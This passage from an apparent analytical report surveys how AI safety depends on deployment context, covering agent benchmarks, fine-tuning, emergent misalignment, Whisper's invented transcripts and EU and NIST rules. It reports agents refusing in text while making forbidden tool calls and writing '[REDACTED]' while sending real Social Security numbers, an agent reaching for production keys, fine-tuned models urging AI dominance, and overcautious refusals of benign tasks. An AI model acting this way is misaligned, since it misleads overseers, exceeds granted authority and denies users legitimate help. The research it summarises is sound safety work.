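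*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap. Its 110 malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment, each require two to eight tools. On a subset rewritten for chat, GPT-4o refused 72.7% of requests as a chatbot and 50.0% as an agent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. These percentages fit a sample of 44 requests, although the paper mentions 76. If the sample was 44, Sonnet's gap is three requests. The agents' system prompt also told them to call all necessary tools and not to ask the user questions, which may have discouraged refusals. Adding an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on the main test from 48.9% to 82.6%.

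Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five open-weight models the same 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools. They then counted how often each model made an unsafe tool call on requests it had refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal |
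|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Command R looks safest in the last column mainly because it seldom used tools. It called one on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named the tools to use, so this difference in wording may explain part of the gap between the settings.

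Gupta and colleagues also measured a signal inside the models that separates harmful from harmless requests. In four of the five models the signal was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weak signal predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all rather than by improving its judgement.

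The problem also occurs in larger models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 trials with simulated tools. Sometimes a model refused the request in its final message after already carrying it out through tool calls. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 trials but made a forbidden call in 211 of them. In some of its failures, it wrote "[REDACTED]" in the answer while sending the real Social Security numbers to a tool. A reviewer who read only the final messages would have counted many of these trials as successes.

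The system prompt had a large effect on how often models made forbidden calls. GPT-5.2 made none in 73% of the harmful trials when the prompt stressed authorisation and privacy, but in 16% when it encouraged tool use. Claude's figures were 95% and 74%. Claude's lead came largely from avoiding tools. Under a neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of trials. For every model, between 11% and 24% of the trials with a tool call had no forbidden calls.

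These rates probably overstate how often the models would do harm in practice. Five of the seven harmful scenarios used wording meant to get past refusals. In four of the six subject areas, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so a model that opened a file to find out what was in it would have failed.

Training a model to be safer under one set of conditions can make it less safe under another. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. It rejected more than 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark. But in an agent with a tool for deleting accounts, it carried out 78% of malicious deletion requests that lacked the usual warning words. Before the fine-tuning, the model had refused these requests. The fine-tuning had apparently taught it to recognize the vocabulary of the benchmark's attacks.

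### The surrounding software

A model can also lose or gain a safety property without a change to its weights. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks when the software around them had no separate step for considering safety and no explicit way to refuse. With both, they refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks and still completed 93% and 99% of benign ones.

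Model developers rely on surrounding software in their own products. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. Developers who use the model through the API write their own system prompt or none, so they don't automatically get the correction. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

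The newest models do far better as agents than GPT-4o did, though some of the improvement comes from not finishing their tasks. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, and pairs each harmful task with a similar benign one. In the paper, "effort" means how much the model reasons before acting.

| Model and effort | Harmful task: did the harm | Harmful task: never finished | Benign twin: completed | Benign twin: stopped, naming a risk |
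|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 0.4% | 78.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0.2% | 32.0% | 41.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 3.6% | 26.0% | 83.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 0.2% | 94.7% | 24.2% | 0.4% |

At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol did harm in only 0.2% of runs, but it also failed to finish most of the benign tasks. *SEAM* therefore doesn't treat the high-effort results as evidence of greater safety. Opus 5.5 at low effort succeeded more clearly, because it stopped and named the risk in 90.3% of the harmful runs. Kumar's 2024 results don't reliably predict how such a model behaves.

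### Fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose

A company that fine-tunes a model usually wants to teach it a tone, a format or a subject, and doesn't mean to affect its refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning can weaken them anyway. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on general instruction examples, including those Stanford used for Alpaca, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of fully harmful answers rose from about 5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to about 16% for a small Llama 2 model.

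Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the likely cause still applies. Nearly every example in an ordinary training set shows an assistant doing what the user asked. Training on thousands of these examples makes a model more likely to comply in general, and nothing in the set counteracts this.

Fine-tuning a model on flawed examples in one domain can change its behavior in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers contained things like praise for tyrants or calls for AI to dominate humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions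 that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same insecure code but had the users say they needed it for a security class. The model trained on this version didn't become misaligned. The code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to have depended on whether the assistant was deceiving the user.

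The misaligned model also continued to refuse most openly harmful requests. A company that checked a fine-tuned model only with a refusal test could have approved it.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect with other data, such as bad medical advice, and in a model with only half a billion weights. The effect may be fairly easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) largely restored a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred good examples. Most companies' data would also be much better than the data in these experiments, where nearly every example was bad. These results don't show how much risk a firm takes when it fine-tunes a model on its old code, which has only occasional vulnerabilities.

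### Compressed models and other languages

Hosts can compress a model by quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, or by pruning, which deletes some of them. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compared several compression methods on tests of trustworthiness, including harmful content, privacy and fairness. Storing the weights in 4 bits left the results close to the original model's, but storing them in 3 bits or removing half of them made the results considerably worse.

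Moderate quantisation seems to preserve safety training fairly well, at least in the 2024 models. But a downstream developer can't choose the 4-bit version over the 3-bit one unless the host discloses which it runs.

The language a model is used in can change with the user, even when the developer changes nothing. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in languages with large, medium and small amounts of training text. Among people writing in their own language with no intention of evading safeguards, users of the languages with the least text were about three times as likely to get harmful content as users of those with the most.

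Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but many tests don't cover it. All the prompts in *AgentHarm* are in English. When a Bengali-speaking shopkeeper gives an agent access to her accounts, her use differs from ordinary English chat in two ways, and testing agents and Bengali separately wouldn't show how those differences interact.

### Long conversations

The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 failed people who wanted personal advice. That August, OpenAI described a related weakness of ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but gives an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages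 over a long time.

OpenAI gave no failure rates in that post. The explanation is plausible because a long conversation gives the model far more text to continue than the short examples in most refusal training, and much of that text is the model's own sympathetic and agreeable replies. But people who have long emotional conversations also differ from other users, so comparing real conversations by length alone would partly measure differences between users.

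By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its newest model behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. It also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Even a failure rate well below 5% would affect many of them. Tests made of single questions would miss failures that occur only in long conversations.

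### The argument that safety is not a model property

These results all depend on conditions, but they don't show whether developers could fix the problem with better training. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, argue that for most misuse they couldn't. Their four-step argument uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures people to a harmful web page or attachment.

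1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside it. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and only the page it links to is malicious.
2. The model doesn't have those facts, and a person who intends harm can withhold them.
3. A harmful request and an innocent one can therefore look the same to the model, and it has no basis for treating them differently.
4. The developer must then choose between a model that helps with both and one that refuses both. Refusing to write any emails would be absurd.

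They conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

The argument is sound for a single request, and a more intelligent model wouldn't change the third step. The argument's implications depend on the fourth step, because refusing everyone does more harm in some cases than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their argument, but withdrew the exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They still consider a ban on all nude images a reasonable tradeoff for many developers, since it burdens legitimate users much less than a ban on emails would.

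They do make some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to produce them without more context. They also limit their argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. These exceptions bring their position closer to Cullen's (2024) reply than the titles suggest. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* objects to blanket statements and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting.

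The argument also explains less of the experimental evidence than it might seem to. In *AgentHarm*, the user openly asks the agent to order a forged passport. The model has all the facts it needs to refuse, and in chat it usually would. When it complies as an agent, it does so because its training didn't carry over from chat, and better training could in principle correct that. *SEAM*'s results for Opus 5.5 suggest that developers have corrected much of this problem.

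### Leaving knowledge out

Some dangerous requests require specialised knowledge, and a developer can try to keep that knowledge out of the training data. A model without that knowledge can't supply it to anyone, so the developer doesn't have to judge users' intentions.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data that excluded documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The models did much worse on questions about that material and about as well on other subjects. They still lacked that knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the removed text, a far more severe test than the ordinary fine-tuning that weakened refusals in the study by Qi and colleagues.

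But the models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. This safety property therefore also depends on the model's tools, since a filtered model with a search tool may recover much of what the filter removed if the information is online.

Filtering also does nothing to prevent phishing, which needs no rare knowledge, and it denies vaccine researchers the knowledge it removes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most questions a bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary laboratory biology, which a developer can't remove without making the model useless to biologists. There is little evidence from the largest models. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz says the model is weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. His claim is worth investigating, but it doesn't separate the effect of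 the omitted training from that of the model's other differences.

### Inferring the context

A capable model can also infer unstated facts. If a man asks how to read his wife's messages without her noticing, the model can infer that she hasn't agreed. Opus 5.5's results in *SEAM* show that a current model can often tell a harmful computer task from its benign counterpart. This ability weakens the second step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument when users are careless or impulsive and reveal their intent, but it does little against a careful criminal, who can leave out every clue.

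Inference also produces false alarms. Opus 5.5 stopped and cited a risk in 16.0% of the benign twins. If one task in 1,000 were harmful and the model stopped at that rate on all the others, it would interrupt about 160 harmless tasks for each harmful one. The real ratio should be much lower, because the twins were designed to resemble harmful tasks and most office work doesn't.

Some refusals seem to have little to do with context. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain reward and a gamble. In one task about the model's own autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option came first. The refusals came with a safety filter code but no reason, so the filter may have caused them rather than the model's own judgement. Either way, the refusals are a problem for a developer whose product depends on the answers.

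### What agents can see

Giving a model more of a job gives it more evidence about the job's purpose. A chatbot that only writes a phishing email can't see the page behind the link, but an agent that also builds the page and sends the email to a list of strangers can see the whole scheme. Agents can also open attachments and check who owns a file. This extra evidence further weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's second step.

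*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested computer-using agents on 300 tasks with harmless-looking instructions. In some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, the agent ran a script without first reading it, so it didn't see the harmful content. In others, it saw the harmful content but didn't treat the next action as something to refuse. The paper attributes this to training that covered producing harmful content but not helping harm along in other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided some of these failures but shared others.

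Li and Zhao argue that, more importantly, agents don't know what the user has authorised them to do. An action is acceptable only if the authority it uses falls within the authority the user granted. The command to delete account 7731 is the same whether the deletion is routine maintenance or a disaster. They conclude that because the text the model reads doesn't include the authority the user granted, no amount of training can make a model respect it, and software outside the model has to check each action.

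Their conclusion is too strong as a general rule. A user or developer can write the permissions into the prompt, and in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, instructions to check authorisation reduced forbidden calls in all six models. But a written permission can be false. In one of their trials, Claude recognised that the prompt was trying to manipulate it, then tried to read four production passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The controls blocked those calls, but the same calls would have gone through in the trials without such controls.

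### Which properties carry over

Of the safety properties researchers have tested across several changes, a model's lack of certain knowledge holds up best. It persists through rewording and extensive fine-tuning, and fails mainly when a tool or a user supplies what the developer left out. Safety training as a whole seems to survive 4-bit compression, though the evidence for that is older and narrower.

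Refusals of openly harmful requests come next, but they vary widely between models and depend on the system prompt. Refusals that require no outside facts, such as refusals to make sexual images of children, should carry over better than those that depend on the user's purpose. This follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, but none of these experiments measured the two kinds separately. Fine-tuning can weaken both.

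A model's ability to stay within the authority a user meant to give transfers worst to new settings, because it depends on facts that differ from one office to the next. Li and Zhao cite tests in which leading models handled everyday requests with no attacker involved. The models often chose a tool with access to a whole account over one limited to a single folder, because the broader tool needed fewer details to run. They used only the authority the task required, from start to finish, on fewer than 15% of requests.

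## Anticipating uses before and after release

A safety test covers stated conditions of use, so to choose the right conditions, developers have to predict how people will use a model. They can try to list its uses, or they can list the assumptions behind its design and check each new use against them.

Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose tool. The 696,291 MCP tools that Cohere counted could form about 242 billion pairs, and each pair could have any number of uses. A list of likely uses still helps with common cases, but a developer can't tell from it which uses are missing.

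Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) warned the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was preparing a framework for managing AI risks, that assessing only a system's intended uses could miss other foreseeable ones. They suggested a quick, low-effort test of a system's generality, meaning how many kinds of task people could adapt it to, so that developers could examine the most general systems more closely and for longer. That makes sense for GPT-3, which they cited, but a model with a single function can also have many uses. A speech-transcription model, for example, only turns speech into text, but people can use it for podcasts, police interviews and hospital appointments.

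A list of design assumptions is shorter than a list of predicted uses, and a developer can reuse it. It states what the input has to contain, who supplies the input, who checks the output and what happens when the output is wrong. Anyone with a new use in mind can compare it with each assumption, even if nobody predicted that use. This list can also be incomplete, since people tend to overlook a condition that has never failed. However, one entry can cover many uses. For example, courts, hospitals and subtitlers all need some way to check a transcript against what people said.

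### Whisper in medical records

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in September 2022 and published its weights. Hugging Face's *Whisper* is a model card (a document describing a model), partly copied from OpenAI's own. The card lists AI researchers as the main intended users and recommends against using Whisper in high-risk domains such as decision-making, but acknowledges that nobody can restrict a released model to "intended" uses. It also warns that transcripts may include text that nobody spoke. OpenAI suggests this happens because Whisper predicts likely next words while transcribing the audio.

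Hospitals nonetheless used Whisper to transcribe medical visits. In *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Nabla, which had fine-tuned the model on medical language, estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. The company said it knew the tool sometimes invented text and was working to reduce this, and it required clinicians to edit and approve each note.

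The strength of the warning about Whisper depended on where a developer got the model. In *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, OpenAI told Fox that its policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper through its API, while the card for the downloadable model only recommends against them. Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *openai-whisper-large*, only advises using the model "with caution" in high-risk domains.

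In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. They took 13,140 recordings, averaging about ten seconds, from interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In spring 2023 they ran each recording through OpenAI's API twice. They looked for cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said, then checked these by hand.

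They confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Those recordings produced 312 faulty transcripts out of 26,280, or about 1.2%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was the same both times. Of the faulty transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up health condition. Burke and Schellmann mention a transcript in which Whisper invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

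Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of other speakers. Silence seems to explain much of the gap. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. Once Koenecke and colleagues accounted for silence, the number of words and the speakers' backgrounds, the difference associated with aphasia was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

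None of these recordings came from a medical appointment, and Nabla had altered its model, so the rate doesn't directly apply to its transcripts. As an illustration, though, a 15-minute appointment contains 90 ten-second segments. If each had an independent 1.2% chance of containing invented text, about two in three appointments would have some. Developers told Burke and Schellmann about much higher rates, and one researcher reported invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. The two figures may not conflict, because Whisper has far more chances to invent text in a whole meeting than in ten seconds of speech.

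### The assumptions that failed

With hindsight, it is possible to reconstruct several assumptions that make Whisper safe to use, and compare a journalist's interview with a medical appointment.

| Assumption | Journalist transcribing her own interview | Doctor's notes |
|---|---|---|
| The recording is mostly speech | Usually true | Patients pause, and doctors stop talking to examine them |
| The reader can spot a mistake | She remembers the conversation | An invented sentence reads fluently, and the doctor may have seen ten patients since |
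| Someone can check the recording | She keeps it | Nabla's tool erases it |
| A few wrong words do little harm | She can publish a correction | One invented drug could affect treatment |
| Speakers resemble those in the tests | Depends on the guest | Some patients have had strokes or find it hard to speak |

The usual measure of transcription accuracy also treats all wrong words as equally harmful. The word error rate is

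WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. Suppose an appointment contains 1,000 words. A program that misspells 20 of them harmlessly has an error rate of 2%, while one that adds a five-word sentence about a nonexistent drug scores better, at 0.5%. If nobody speaks, N is zero and the rate is undefined. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore measures how often Whisper writes anything at all when there is no speech.

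Deaf viewers who rely on automatic subtitles also can't compare them with the sound, so they can't notice an invented line. A list that included the assumption that users can check the text against the recording would have alerted both subtitlers and hospitals, even if its author had thought of neither.

OpenAI might not have anticipated in 2022 that a customer would delete the audio, since few people would expect that. Nabla knew, because it chose to delete the recordings for what it called data safety reasons. The method therefore works best when the original developer publishes its assumptions and the downstream developer, who knows the product, checks them and adds to them.

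### Whisper since 2023

OpenAI's own service soon improved. In the spring, 83% of the transcripts of the 187 problem recordings had contained invented text. When Koenecke and colleagues ran those recordings again in December 2023, only 12 still produced any, a drop that chance can't explain. In a random sample of 250 recordings, they found one new case of invented text.

Developers who downloaded the model still face the problem. Earlier research cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.88% on their own test set. Neither figure can be compared with the 1.4% for interviews, because both come from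 clips without speech.

Researchers have found several partial remedies. Aparin and colleagues adjusted signals inside the model while it ran and reduced their figure to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% without that loss. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the phrases Whisper invents most often, so that software can filter them out. Such a filter should catch "Thanks for watching" more reliably than a drug name that Whisper invents only once. Each remedy helps only the users of products whose developers install it.

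The fault may also spread through training. Distil-Whisper, a smaller model, learned from Whisper's transcripts, so *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that a defect in Whisper is "not contained to Whisper". But a model trained this way doesn't necessarily inherit the whole fault. According to earlier research cited in *Calm-Whisper*, Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

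Models from other companies can also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other speech models wrote text for 25% to 36% of the files in a noise test. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%, on a test set its authors had put together. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, but they had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them.

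### Looking for problems before release

Software designers often write use cases, which are short accounts of how someone gets something done with a system. A misuse case is a similar account of someone who wants to cause harm. A designer of medical transcription software might describe a man who obtains his ex-wife's transcript by calling the clinic and pretending to be her, and then add an identity check to stop him. Misuse cases work well for harms that someone intends, but Whisper can insert a nonexistent drug into a transcript without anyone attacking it.

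Threat modelling is more systematic. The designers draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, mark each point where it passes from one party's control to another's, and ask what could go wrong there. Many use a Microsoft checklist called STRIDE, which covers false identities, tampering, users denying what they did, leaks, loss of service and excess privileges. The analysis can miss threats that arise from uses the diagram leaves out. A diagram of MCP's stdio transport running on a developer's laptop, for example, would show the developer writing the launch command. A web application that lets visitors supply that command would need a new diagram.

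In red teaming, people try to make a working system fail. They can find faults that nobody predicted, because they observe what the system does instead of reasoning from a plan. But their findings depend on which tests they choose. A red team that gave Whisper only difficult accents would have missed the made-up text that a minute of silence can trigger. Testers who concentrate on malicious users can also overlook the risk to lonely ones, as the sycophantic ChatGPT update showed.

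In a staged release, the developer first releases a weaker version, or gives access to a smaller group, and watches what happens. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019 because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It reported no strong evidence of misuse before publishing the largest version. A month later, that version became the basis of AI Dungeon 2, a popular text-adventure game. Staging can therefore miss uses that depend on the full version or on one inventive person. It also delays access for legitimate users, which is justified only if somebody studies the early stages and is prepared to stop the release.

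### Monitoring real use

After release, a developer that runs a model on its own machines can look at what people ask. Reading their conversations would invade their privacy, so Anthropic built Clio, a system that summarises them in bulk. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from such summaries, describes how Clio works.

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of the user's request, leaving out personal details.
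2. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings.
3. The system removes small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, and a model summarises the rest.
4. Another model rates each summary for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, so that the system can catch personal details that got through.

*Clio* (2024) acknowledges that these safeguards can fail together, and that a summary may reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any individual.

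Removing small groups protects people with unusual requests, but it also hides new uses, which usually start small. Suppose a use accounts for one conversation in 100,000. An analyst who samples a million conversations will see about ten examples, too few to avoid removal. On a service as large as ChatGPT, the same share would be about 25,000 messages a day.

When Anthropic applied Clio to a million Claude conversations in 2024, programming was, unsurprisingly, the most common use. But the analysts also found groups of people interpreting dreams, preparing for disasters and playing Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes misclassified the fictional fights in these games as real violence.

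OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-3. Before release, the company worried a great deal about political disinformation. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), it reported that misuses included writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had either not anticipated some of these misuses or not expected them to be so common.

Public impressions of AI use can also be wrong. In 2025 a widely shared Harvard Business Review article, based largely on online forum posts, ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. Later that year, *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. People who post on a forum about an AI companion are probably not typical users. The study also found that the share of messages unrelated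 to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, although companies had mostly promoted generative AI for work.

The study covered only consumer accounts, so it shows nothing about the products that downstream developers build on OpenAI's API. The AI Security Institute's count of tool downloads covers some of this downstream development, but a download doesn't show what a tool was for. Developers see even less of how a model is used when they publish its weights. Hugging Face recorded more than 4.2 million downloads of one version of Whisper in a month, but OpenAI couldn't tell from them whether the model would be used in a hospital.

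### An audit of three AI standards

Organisations often use published frameworks to help them anticipate risks. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a line-by-line audit of three of them: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data-protection toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers looked for recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. They counted 136 concerns, and four industry experts reviewed a selection of their findings.

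| Cause | NIST | ICO | ALTAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing steps or details | 32 | 9 | 19 | 60 |
| Vague wording | 20 | 8 | 5 | 33 |
| Weak protection of data | 16 | 11 | 4 | 31 |
| Rules nobody can enforce | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

None of these categories is for unforeseen uses. The paper mentions such uses once, in its introduction, as something the frameworks handle badly, but gives no count. Some of the 60 concerns about missing steps may involve them, but the total of 136 isn't evidence of how well the frameworks handle unforeseen uses. NIST's framework includes a general instruction for organisations to track unanticipated risks, but it is easy to satisfy with paperwork alone.

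The paper's severity scores are also inconsistent. It gives the share of serious concerns in NIST's framework as 69.23% in one place and 56.41% in another, while its own list of risk levels implies about 63%. It reports 80% for the ICO's toolkit and 75% for ALTAI, but the same list gives 63% and 61%, so the three frameworks may be closer in severity than the paper's ranking suggests.

The paper is more useful as a description of an unanticipated use. The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect people's data rights, and ALTAI was written to promote trustworthy AI. Many organisations now treat both as security guides and assume compliance will protect them from attack. The audit measures how badly the documents serve a purpose they were not written for, and the paper says it does not claim they fail at their original one.

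### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from the uses a provider describes. A provider is roughly whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The "intended purpose" is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

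Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, providers must assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also monitor their systems after sale and assess any further risks they find. Because advertising helps define a system's intended purpose, a company can't disclaim medical use in its manual while promoting the product to hospitals. What is foreseeable can also change. A developer of transcription software might have argued in 2022 that it couldn't predict hospitals would use its product and delete the recordings, but it would struggle to argue this after the press reported the software's use in 7 million medical visits.

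A purpose-based test doesn't suit a model with no particular purpose, so the Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. These providers must document their models, give downstream developers the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its provider must also test it adversarially, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

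The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a speech-to-text model as an example of a model that is not general-purpose, because it performs only a narrow set of tasks. A model like Whisper therefore falls outside the duties for general-purpose models despite its many uses, although the same narrow focus might be why it would pass a test of generality.

One way a downstream developer can take on a provider's duties is by changing what a system is for. If the letting-software firm sold its assistant to employers for ranking job applicants, the assistant would become a high-risk system and the firm its provider. The original provider would generally have to supply the firm with information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The rule puts the provider's duties on the party most likely to know about the new use.

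The other way is to modify a general-purpose model heavily. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier normally becomes the provider of the new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, far beyond an ordinary firm's budget. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computation is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Training on the 6,000 coding exchanges that made GPT-4o praise tyrants would have fallen far below the threshold.

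### NIST's work on agents

In the United States, NIST is trying to develop standards for agents while the technology is still young. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, launched a programme for this in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards, help for open protocols, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity.

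The initiative began mainly with consultation. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the center had asked in January for information on how to develop and deploy agents securely, with answers due by 9 March. NIST also invited comments until 2 April on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation, and planned listening sessions for particular sectors. Research and guidelines were to follow, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

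Identity and authorisation are sensible places to start, because uncertainty about who is making a request caused trouble for MCP servers, shopping sites and subscription services. Sector-by-sector sessions could reveal assumptions that protocol designers don't know they are making. For instance, a hospital administrator might point out that several nurses share one login. But the guidelines will be voluntary, so they will depend on the companies that already control the main protocols.

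### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology easily when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

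*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report on workshops about AI standards, warns that standards tied to a particular AI architecture may soon be out of date, which is an argument against writing them early. But formal rules can take a long time to write, so waiting has risks too. MCP became common infrastructure in about a year, while presenters at the workshops said that a new American workplace-safety rule can take 10 to 12 years.

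Whisper fits the dilemma less well because ignorance wasn't the main obstacle. OpenAI knew in 2022 that the model invented text and warned against high-risk uses, but the warning placed no obligation on anyone who downloaded the weights. Later changes weren't always difficult, either. OpenAI greatly improved its hosted service within about 15 months, and in 2025 it began withdrawing the sycophantic ChatGPT update after three days.

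How hard it is to make a late change seems to depend more on how many people have to act than on the technology's age. OpenAI can update its service without asking its customers. Thousands of developers would each have to learn of the fault, install a fix and retest their products to repair the downloaded copies of Whisper. Even then, nobody could check the notes from medical visits whose recordings no longer exist.

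## Constraining uses by design, and the case for leaving them open

If fixing a problem after release depends on thousands of people, designers have good reason to limit risky uses beforehand, and they can do so in several places. Suppose the letting agents' assistant has access to a calendar, an email account and a database of tenants.

| Place | How it could limit the assistant | How the limit could fail |
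|---|---|---|
| Specification | The database's protocol has no message for deleting a tenant | Developers write "DELETE" in a notes field |
| Default settings | The assistant only drafts emails until someone turns on sending | A user turns it on for one email and leaves it on |
| Permissions | Its login can read tenants' names but not their bank details | The database has only one kind of login, which can read everything |
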